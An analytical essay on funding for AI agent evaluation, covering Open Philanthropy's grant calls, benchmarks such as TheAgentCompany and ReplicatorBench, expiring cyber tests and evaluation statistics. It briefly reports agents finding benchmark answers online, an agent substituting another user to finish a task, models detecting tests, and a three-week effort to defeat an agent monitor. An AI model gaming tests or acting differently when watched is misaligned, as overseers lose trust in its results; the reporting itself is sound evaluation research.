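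In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation has used agent evaluations that other funders paid for. The center is part of NIST, which scored DARPA's speech tests. When it was called the US AI Safety Institute, it and its British counterpart tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their release. Their tests included LAB-Bench and Cybench, two benchmarks funded through Open Philanthropy's first call. The National Science Foundation's 2023 call for safe learning-enabled systems and DARPA's work on measuring AI cover AI systems in general rather than agents.

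Companies have also issued calls. GrantExec, a website that lists grants, describes an Anthropic program that invites outside organizations to build evaluations for the company's safety policy and reviews proposals on a rolling basis. Snorkel AI, a data company, runs Open Benchmarks Grants. The company's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1* describes one benchmark listed under that program, which has 122 public tasks from 55 kinds of business and a leaderboard that includes models from the second half of 2026. The leading model fully passed 45.9% of the tasks but scored 77.4%, so it got much of the way through many tasks it did not finish.

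In 2026, Google DeepMind, Schmidt Sciences and partners opened a call for research on multi-agent safety, which concerns the risks that arise when many agents interact. The Toronto and King's College projects had already begun to study these risks with smaller grants.

| Call | Grant size | Maximum length | Who could apply | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy, 2023 | $0.3–3 million | 2 years | Anyone | $25 million in grants |
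| Open Philanthropy, 2025 | $0.2–5 million | Not specified | Anyone | No total on the call's page |
| AI Safety Fund, 2024 | Up to $500,000 | 1 year | Researchers, nonprofits and some companies | Part of a $5 million round with 11 winners |
| UK AI Security Institute, from 2024 | Up to £200,000 | About 1 year | Universities, businesses and nonprofits, in any country | 20 projects, several on agents |

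### What the grantees were doing before

Eight of the grants from Open Philanthropy's first call add up to about $9.5 million, or 38% of the total. The largest, $2.94 million, went to a Stanford group under Percy Liang for a benchmark of agents' hacking abilities (Open Philanthropy's record of the grant lists no end date). Several recipients already had tools or funding to build on. A team at the University of California, Berkeley, received $739,866 from Open Philanthropy to build a benchmark with its existing framework. The Algorithmic Research Group received $1.05 million in August 2024, about a year after an earlier grant from the same funder, according to Good Ventures' *Algorithmic Research Group — Language Model Capabilities Benchmarking (2024)*. At Oxford, Jakob Foerster received $622,167 to test whether language models can replicate results from computational science papers, according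 to Open Philanthropy.

*Carnegie Mellon.* Open Philanthropy gave $547,452 to Graham Neubig's group for a benchmark based on the work of software engineers, managers and accountants. The group was already well established in the subject. Neubig had co-created WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on websites, which the call had cited as an example of an eligible project.

The result was TheAgentCompany, a simulated software company with its own websites, files and chat program. Language models play the colleagues, and an agent must sometimes message them to get information. Twenty students, software engineers and project managers spent about 3,000 hours over more than two months creating the tasks. The best agent at the time, which used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, completed 30% of them at about $4 a task. Agents did better on programming than on administrative and financial work, even though most people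 would find programming harder. One agent that could not find the right person in the chat program gave another user that person's name.

Most of the agents in the experiments ran on OpenHands, software that Neubig's group helped develop. In Xu and colleagues' tests with GPT-4o, OpenHands completed 8.6% of the tasks and a rival system completed 4.0%. The comparison may well be right, but the people who designed the test had an interest in OpenHands. The paper appeared in 2025 at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. It is less clear whether AI companies use the benchmark to test new models.

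Karthik Narasimhan's group at Princeton received $1,045,620 from Open Philanthropy in May 2024. Before the call opened, the group had helped create SWE-bench, which tests whether an agent can fix real problems in open-source software. *SWE-bench Multimodal* (2024) extends the test to software with visual elements and credits Open Philanthropy, Oracle and the National Science Foundation for funding.

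Willison (2026), in *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update*, describes the original SWE-bench as one of the benchmarks AI companies love to include in their announcements, and reports that its maintainers had just run all the current models on its 2,294 problems. But its popularity isn't evidence that the call worked, because the benchmark existed before the call. The fair test is whether researchers adopted the multimodal version, which the grant helped pay for.

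*Princeton, AI research.* Open Philanthropy also gave Arvind Narayanan $863,143 for a benchmark of agents' ability to do AI research and development. In September 2024, two months after the call closed, his group published *CORE-Bench* (Siegel, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of 270 tasks in which agents reproduce the results of 90 scientific papers from their code and data. Its acknowledgments do not mention Open Philanthropy, and the group must have started the work well before September.

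In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, the same group's next project, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) built a common system for running agent tests and used it to run 9 models on 9 benchmarks. The 21,730 attempts cost about $40,000. They then used a language model to search the records of some attempts for behavior that scores don't show. In eight cases, an agent had found the answers to a benchmark online instead of solving the task. One widely used agent for a customer service benchmark contained some of the test's own examples, which made its scores meaningless.

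This work credits Open Philanthropy and Schmidt Sciences, among others. The grant was for a benchmark, but its most lasting product may be a tool that other benchmarks can use. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026) notes that the leaderboard is only as good as its tasks, and criticizes CORE-Bench for drawing its papers from a website where most projects are already easy to reproduce.

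The Center for Open Science, a nonprofit known for organizing attempts to repeat published experiments, came from outside the field. Open Philanthropy gave it $1.7 million over two years to test how well language models can evaluate, replicate and conduct research. Wu (2024), in *Benchmark*, lists its partners at Pennsylvania State University, Notre Dame and Old Dominion University. The team did have experience with the subject, since these partners included Qingyun Wu, a co-creator of AutoGen, a popular framework for building agents.

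*ReplicatorBench* (Nguyen, Obadage and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 39 published claims from the social and behavioral sciences. Humans had already tried to replicate all of them for SCORE, an earlier DARPA program that the center helped run. Twenty replicated and 19 did not. The best agent, running on GPT-5, reached the same verdict as the humans on 30 of the 39, while guessing would match about half. It was much worse at finding the new data that a replication needs. For 19 studies whose data were available online, it found at least one of the right sources for 12 and all the right sources for only 3.

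The center was slower to publish than the experienced agent groups. Good Ventures' *Center for Open Science — LLM Research Benchmark* dates the grant to July 2024, and the paper appeared in February 2026, about five months before the two-year grant was due to end. But the center had a collection of careful human replications to compare agents with, which few agent researchers had. According to Center for Open Science's *Benchmarking LLM Agents on Scientific Tasks* (2026), Princeton's leaderboard has accepted ReplicatorBench, so other groups can run it on new models. The center is working on another benchmark, about whether agents reach the same conclusion when they analyze the same data in different reasonable ways, and plans later ones on peer review and original research.

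The call mostly paid experienced groups to do more of what they were already doing, as most of NIH's and the European funders' targeted calls did. The money may still have been useful, because a benchmark that takes 3,000 hours to build is hard for a university group to take on without a grant, and *SWE-bench Multimodal* might not exist without one. But the grantees' records can't show how many people joined the field because of the call. Finding out would require following the students and engineers who wrote the tasks.

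### Did the grants speed up AI?

Open Philanthropy funds this research partly because it worries about powerful AI, and some critics objected that its grants might bring such AI sooner. They pointed out that two grants had gone to professors who build agents. Neubig had co-founded All Hands AI, the company behind OpenHands, and Narasimhan's stated research goal was to build intelligent agents. Money for a benchmark could free such people to spend more time on their agents. A good benchmark could also speed up progress by giving every developer a target.

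Open Philanthropy had anticipated much of this. It acknowledged in the call that the funding might accelerate "extremely powerful and dangerous AI" but judged that the benefits were greater. It expected better measurements to help experts agree on how close such systems were and help governments set rules in time. Its slides for applicants, *Two new RFPs on the real-world impacts of LLMs*, list projects to build more capable agents as out of scope and suggest that keeping a benchmark private can reduce some risks.

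Before the launch, Cotra also sent a survey to 47 senior people working on catastrophic risks from AI. Cotra told them that the work would probably bring superhuman AI somewhat sooner and asked whether it would still do more good than harm. Of the 30 who replied, 25 were positive or leaned positive, four had no idea and one leaned negative. Eleven had felt torn at first. One respondent worried that evaluations could create a false sense of security, since nobody had a workable plan for what to do if a test showed danger. Another would have objected to grants that paid for multimillion-dollar training runs, but not to smaller ones.

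The survey is good evidence that Open Philanthropy did not act against the wishes of most experts who shared its concerns, but weaker evidence that those experts were right. Cotra chose whom to survey, and the respondents knew their answers would go to someone with influence over funding in their field. They were also predicting an effect that nobody had measured.

The worry about paying agent builders seems minor to me. The two grants totaled about $1.6 million, little compared with what companies spend on coding agents, and a funder can easily check whether a group has delivered a benchmark. Building a benchmark does involve some work on agents, because grantees have to show what current models can do. Siegel and colleagues, for example, raised a general-purpose agent's score on their hardest tasks from 6.7% to 21.5% with a few days of changes. Most of the changes were hints about the benchmark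 itself, so they probably did little to improve agents in general.

The worry about targets is more serious, and one of the grantees' own papers supports it. Xu and colleagues suggest that agents are better at programming than at office work partly because developers have concentrated on well-known programming benchmarks, including SWE-bench, and partly because programming has far more public training data. If the focus on benchmarks matters much, a popular benchmark of accounting or management tasks could lead companies to automate those jobs sooner.

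SWE-bench can't show how much Open Philanthropy contributed to this, because the benchmark came before the call and companies had strong commercial reasons to improve coding agents anyway. TheAgentCompany is a better test. If agents' scores on its financial and administrative tasks rose faster after the benchmark's release than their scores on similar office tasks with no well-known benchmark, that would suggest the grant helped speed up progress. The comparison should use tasks developers have not seen, since a company could otherwise raise its score by training on the published ones.

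The benefits are also only partly visible. Governments have used Cybench and LAB-Bench to test models before release, which is close to what Open Philanthropy hoped for. Its larger hope was that the scores would change the minds of people who began with opposite views about AI. Checking that would require asking the same skeptics and worried experts for forecasts before and after they saw the scores.

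## Whether agent evaluation could outlast its calls

Most research on testing AI systems comes from people the calls never funded. *Harder Than the Task* (Barres, Barton and colleagues, 2026) counted 6,181 papers that mainly introduce a benchmark among about 66,000 papers at leading AI conferences from 2023 to 2026. Open Philanthropy's first call paid for roughly 20 projects, if the eight grants with known amounts are typical. Even if every project had led to ten such papers, the call would account for about 3% of the total.

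### The four tests today

Agent evaluation does best on the test of whether newcomers enter without the founding money, though the count of papers includes tests of chatbots, image generators and much else. Growth also began before the calls. *Emergent evaluation hubs in a decentralizing large language model ecosystem* (2025) finds that new benchmarks became much more common after 2021 and surged in 2023, and Open Philanthropy announced its call late that year. Benchmark papers listed fewer than 100 author names a year until 2020, then 219 in 2021 and 688 in 2022. A funder who looked only at the years after 2023 could easily mistake this trend for an effect of its call.

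The growth may now be slowing. NeurIPS opened a track for datasets and benchmarks in 2021, and submissions doubled every year until 2024, according to NeurIPS. In 2025 they rose by only about 10%, from 1,820 to 1,995.

Agent evaluation is cheap to enter. A biomedical laboratory may need a $100,000 machine to change topic, but a student can write tasks for an AI system on a laptop. *Twitter thread on AI safety evals* describes evaluations as unusually easy research to start and likely to vary widely in quality. Researchers who spend little to enter a topic also lose little by leaving it, so a crowd of newcomers is weaker evidence of a lasting field here than it would be in virology.

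It is too early to tell whether the people the calls funded will stay in the field. The longest grants from Open Philanthropy's first call should have ended around the middle of 2026, and NIH's grant winners took about five years to drift back to their old topics. Evaluators who leave would most obviously go to AI companies. *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* (Weidinger, Raji and colleagues, 2025) had ten authors, five of whom worked at companies, including Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Anthropic. People also move in the other direction. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) says it recruited leaders from DeepMind and Oxford in its first months.

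Someone who joins a company may go on testing agents but publish less, so counting papers would suggest they had left the field even though their job shows they hadn't. Victor Barres co-wrote a benchmark of customer service agents with Princeton's Karthik Narasimhan in 2025, and by late 2026 was writing about benchmarks at Mercor, a company that supplies AI developers with experts to write and grade tasks. That is only one career, and judging whether agent evaluation could outlast its calls would require the same record for every grantee and every student who wrote tasks.

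The field has acquired institutions quickly. The NeurIPS track had 2,680 reviewers in 2025. The conference accepted 102 of 454 valid workshop proposals for December 2026. At least three of the workshops in Sydney are directly about evaluation: one on trustworthy AI evaluation, one on benchmarks of agents for business tasks, and one called "Who Verifies the Agents?" (NeurIPS, 2026). AISI had more than 30 technical researchers by May 2024. It also belongs to an international network of government bodies that met in Seoul in July 2026 to work on common practices. Outside government, the nonprofit METR tests models before their release and reviews companies' risk reports.

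Evaluators share software as well. AISI released Inspect, its system for running evaluations, in April 2024 and has since added tools for reading records of agents' work and for isolating agents from real networks. *Every Eval Ever* (2026) describes a common format and public repository for results. The shares it gives imply that the repository held roughly 230,000 evaluation runs. Question-answering tests dominate the 25 benchmarks with the most runs. Of these, the closest to agent evaluation is a leaderboard that tests whether models call software functions correctly.

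Academic posts are much harder to find, and reviewers lack enough expertise in the specialized subjects that submissions now cover. Counting vacancies helps little because some listings are not for specific jobs. AISI's jobs page, *Current openings at AI Security Institute*, had eight listings in October 2026, and at least four were general invitations to express interest.

Governments are the main funders of agent evaluation that neither the philanthropies nor the AI companies control. Agent evaluation therefore does better on the funding test than the genomics ethics program, which depends on one NIH institute. The AI Safety Fund is less independent, because the AI companies that helped pay for it also sell the systems its grantees study. The Frontier Model Forum plans to spend what remains of the fund on narrow projects aimed at urgent problems, so grantees can't count on another broad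 call.

### Tests that expire

AISI's hacking tests show that a good test may not last long. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, a 32-step simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. AISI reports that it succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps. AISI then built harder networks in consultation with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. The hardest, Zero Energy, had stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Cracks the UK's Toughest Cyber Test in Five Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that specialists spent five months building it.

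On December 1, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that both models, with their cyber safeguards switched off, had beaten the network in every completed run. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had never done so. *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (Shanklin, 2026) reports that AISI had expected the test to hold "for a lot longer."

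A wider range of difficulty helps a test last. Irregular, a commercial model-testing company, compares the same two OpenAI generations on real hacking problems in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. The success rate rose from 14% with the older model to 63% with the newer one on the easy problems, and from 17% to 39% on the hard ones. Neither model solved any problems in the hardest category, so that part of the test can still measure progress. Open Philanthropy asked for this kind of difficulty scale in 2023.

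None of the precedents had to replace its tests this fast. DARPA's speech researchers could work on one task for years, and researchers can still use old TREC collections to score a new search engine. A benchmark that the best models have beaten can still rank weaker ones, but it no longer measures what the newest systems can do, which is what most funders care about. A student who spends two years on a benchmark may finish after it has stopped being useful for that purpose.

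The fast expiry of tests also keeps up demand for new ones. Wartime malaria researchers may have run out of problems to solve, but agent evaluators probably won't while models keep improving. Demand will support a field only if researchers can carry something from one test to the next. Inspect has outlasted many of the benchmarks that run on it, and so has knowledge about how to test. For example, AISI found that raising the limit on an agent's computing changes its measured ability and how fast the best models seem to improve. That finding also applies to later hacking tests.

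Models also sometimes detect that they are being tested. *Towards a Science of AI Evaluations* (Gal, 2024) compares this problem to Volkswagen's cars, which cut their emissions only in laboratory tests.

### Access, customers and regulators

Evaluators need the cooperation of the companies whose products they study. For its Frontier Risk Report, METR tested internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI and reviewed non-public evidence about whether agents could cause harm inside those companies. METR says the companies could approve which of this evidence it disclosed but had no editorial control. METR also describes another project in which a staff member spent three weeks trying to defeat Anthropic's internal monitoring of agents.

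This access allows research that nobody could do with public models alone. It also gives evaluators a reason to avoid upsetting a company that can refuse them next time, and readers can't see which questions an evaluator chose not to ask. Bioethicists on genome grants faced a similar difficulty, but they could study genetic testing without the genome center's permission, whereas METR needs a developer's permission to study an unreleased model.

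University researchers can work with models whose weights anyone can download, but these trail the best. AISI found that on hacking tasks, recent ones matched closed models released four to seven months earlier, down from a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. Researchers can also pay to use closed models, but many laboratories can't afford to. Weidinger and colleagues note that one run of HELM, a broad set of tests from Stanford, on 30 models in 2022 took $38,000 in fees and 20,000 hours on specialized chips, even though Anthropic and Microsoft let the group use their models for free. Older language benchmarks ran on a laptop within a few hours.

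*Frontier Lag* (2026) screened 112,303 papers to audit how academic papers misrepresent what the best AI can do. The lag between the models tested and the best ones available matters most for advice to governments, because a sound paper on last year's model may still mislead a regulator about this year's.

Geoffrey Irving, AISI's chief scientist when he wrote about joining it in 2024, gives another reason to sustain independent groups. In *Reflections on AISI*, he argues that safety work inside AI companies tends to fall within a narrow set of strategies, and that outside organizations could try others.

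Customers and regulators might sustain agent evaluation even if universities lost interest. AI companies already pay for tests, and *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing the tests* (Constantin, 2026) reported in July that the US government faced an August 1 deadline for new testing standards. Car crash testing is a precedent, since a federal agency and the manufacturers keep it going with little need for a separate academic field.

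As with driverless cars, relying on companies would probably mean less published research and less training of students. A commercial evaluator also has a reason to please the developer who pays for the test. The source of demand would depend partly on who bears the burden of proof. *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad* criticizes current practice for letting companies proceed until somebody else demonstrates danger. If the law instead required developers to demonstrate safety, they would have to pay for far more testing, as drug companies do for clinical trials. That would create many jobs, mostly with the companies and their contractors.

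### Does evaluation need to become a science?

Apollo Research, which tests AI models for safety, argued in *We Need A 'Science of Evals'* (2024) that evaluations were "much more an art than a science." It cited a study in which small changes to prompt format shifted the accuracy of open models by as much as 76 percentage points. Anthropic had found that relabeling the answers from (A) to (1) could move a score by about 5 points. Apollo compared the field to aviation in its early decades, before the industry had agreed on standards and backed them with statistics. It asked public funders and AI companies to pay for research on evaluation methods.

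Weidinger and colleagues say that for evaluation to become a science, researchers would need theories that yield testable predictions, instruments that give consistent results, and a habit of refining both. They give the example of early thermometers, which gave different readings. Physicists learned more about temperature by trying to make them agree. AI researchers more often replace a benchmark than refine it. Critics say the field is particularly short of validity, error bars and replication.

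**Validity.** Weidinger and colleagues cite a count from the end of 2023 in which fewer than 6% of evaluations of generative AI took account of how people interact with the system. Barres and colleagues examined 522 prominent benchmarks and found that only 118, or 23%, were presented as covering any of the conditions that make work in an organization difficult. For instance, a human resources employee working out staff members' start dates after a merger may have to reconcile a handbook, a contract and the memories of former colleagues. A benchmark that supplied all the facts would test only the arithmetic, which is trivial. Two of the benchmark study's four authors work for Mercor, which has a commercial interest in new benchmarks, though anyone could check the count against the benchmarks' own descriptions.

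**Error bars.** Claude Mythos Preview's 3 successes in 10 attempts give a success rate of 30%, but with so few attempts the 95% confidence interval runs from about 7% to 65%. Faisal reports 12 successes in 12 attempts for GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy, which gives an interval from about 74% to 100%. Showing that something almost never happens takes many more runs. If an agent misbehaves with probability *p* on each independent run, the chance of seeing no misbehavior in *n* runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that the rate is below *p*, an evaluator who sees no misbehavior needs

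$$n\ge\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)}\approx\frac{3}{p}$$

Apollo's example of a useful guarantee was that a bad outcome is less likely than 1 in 10,000. Showing this would take about 30,000 runs without that outcome. At $50 a run, the reported cost of GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest attack on Zero Energy, the runs would cost $1.5 million for one question about one model. Evaluators have become better at handling uncertainty since Apollo wrote. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint British and American test of a Chinese model, gives 95% intervals. AISI has also published a tool that keeps running an evaluation where the uncertainty is high and stops where the estimate is precise enough.

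**Replication.** Researchers still get more credit for a new test than for checking an old one. In 2025, 84% of the papers accepted to the NeurIPS track introduced new datasets. The Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge, an annual event for repeating published work across all of machine learning, is now an official part of NeurIPS, and its *MLRC 2026* (2026) lists 16 accepted papers. NeurIPS has also renamed its track "Evaluations & Datasets" and says it now welcomes papers that reproduce or criticize existing tests, including those with negative results. Funders can watch whether the share of such papers rises.

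Some people who share the goal think Apollo overlooked earlier work. *2024 February "AI Evaluation" Digest* (2024) praised the proposal but added comments on "culture, history, and reinventing the wheel." Apollo had acknowledged that fairness and bias researchers had been evaluating AI systems for years.

One can also object that evaluation is engineering and doesn't need the machinery of a discipline. Apollo and Weidinger and colleagues support this objection by comparing evaluation to fields such as aircraft and car safety. Agencies and manufacturers test aircraft and cars against agreed standards, and they improved the tests when accidents showed what was missing. An evaluator can find out whether a model can break into Zero Energy by letting it try.

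The objection works well for successes. One run in which an agent breaks into the network proves that it can, whatever theory of intelligence the evaluator holds. Failures are harder to interpret. GPT-5.6 Sol never solved Zero Energy, but it might have done so with better instructions or more computing power, and repeating similar attempts would not show whether it could. To infer what a model cannot do, or will not do after release, an evaluator needs to know how results in one setting carry over to another. Aircraft engineers can make such inferences using physics and materials science. Evaluators have little comparable knowledge, and commercial testing alone gives nobody much reason to produce it.

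So these questions make a stronger case for an academic field than building the next benchmark does. Open Philanthropy asked for research on those questions in its 2025 call, but applicants mostly proposed benchmarks.

### Design choices and the historical record

| Design choice | Current calls | Closest precedent | Strength of the evidence | Does it transfer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long grants | Mostly two years or less | University laboratories that ARPA funded in the 1960s | Weak: few cases, when universities were growing fast | Yes for people, less for benchmarks |
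| Repeat calls | Two from Open Philanthropy, about 15 months apart | NIH's implementation research and genomics ethics programs | Weak to moderate: long records but no comparison topics | Yes, if the tasks can change |
| Regularly renewed tests | Each group replaces its own | DARPA's speech tests and TREC | Moderate: several fields but no control group | Partly, at a higher cost |
| Student training | Indirect, through grants to professors | NIH's summer institute on implementation research | Fairly strong for winning grants, weaker for staying | Probably, though companies compete for trainees |
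| A neutral host | Several government institutes | NIST's role in speech tests and TREC | Moderate: long use but no trial without a host | Partly, because companies control access |

There is better evidence for uninterrupted funding than for long grants themselves, because Tham and colleagues measured how funding gaps drive students away. A student supported by one-year grants could face several gaps during a typical five-year doctorate. A funder could support a group for five years and let it replace its benchmarks as models improve, since committing to a single benchmark for that long would make little sense.

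Repeat calls let people plan, and a predictable date may matter more than a large prize. Most entrants in the English farm machinery contests, for example, came back to try again. Agent evaluation would need calls that keep the same question but use new tasks, as Open Philanthropy did when it made its second call much harder than its first. An annual call might still be too slow for some subjects, because the best models took only eight months to get from The Last Ones to Zero Energy.

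Regular shared tests suit a field whose benchmarks expire, because the organizers plan from the start to replace each test. They would cost more than in the past, though. TREC cost about $1.5 million a year for all its tasks, whereas building one simulated network took AISI's specialists five months. Keeping the test secret is also harder, because a model that runs only on its developer's computers receives every question there, and the developer could keep a copy.

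The roles have also changed, because in agent evaluation companies build the systems and researchers build the tests. The methods that need comparing are therefore the researchers' own. An organizer could give several groups the same agent, ask each to estimate how often it will leak private data, and check the estimates against what happens in use. The government institutes did something similar in a joint exercise in 2025, which AISI says aimed to improve methods for testing agents on leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cyberattacks.

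The best comparison supports training. Trainees at NIH's week-long summer institute later won larger grants more often than applicants who narrowly missed a place. A similar course in statistics and test design would be cheap and could address the weaknesses that Apollo listed. Its graduates would get more tempting job offers than health researchers do, so the funder should count separately those who keep publishing on evaluation, those who do evaluations privately, and those who leave the subject.

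Agent evaluation already has candidates for a neutral host. AISI and the American center at NIST have technical staff, some access to unreleased models and no product to sell. They are not entirely neutral, since AISI runs its own tests, gives grants to other testers and has research partnerships with Google DeepMind and Microsoft. NIST had a simpler role when it scored speech systems that other people had built. A host inside one government is also exposed to that government's politics, as the cancellation of NIH grants in 2025 showed, so a host shared by several countries would be safer.

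AISI's access also depends on companies' voluntary cooperation. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, describes the institute as "treading a delicate path" as calls for regulation grow. If Parliament gave AISI the power to demand access, researchers who work through it would depend less on the companies' goodwill. But the companies might then share only what the law required, and researchers elsewhere would still have to ask them for access.
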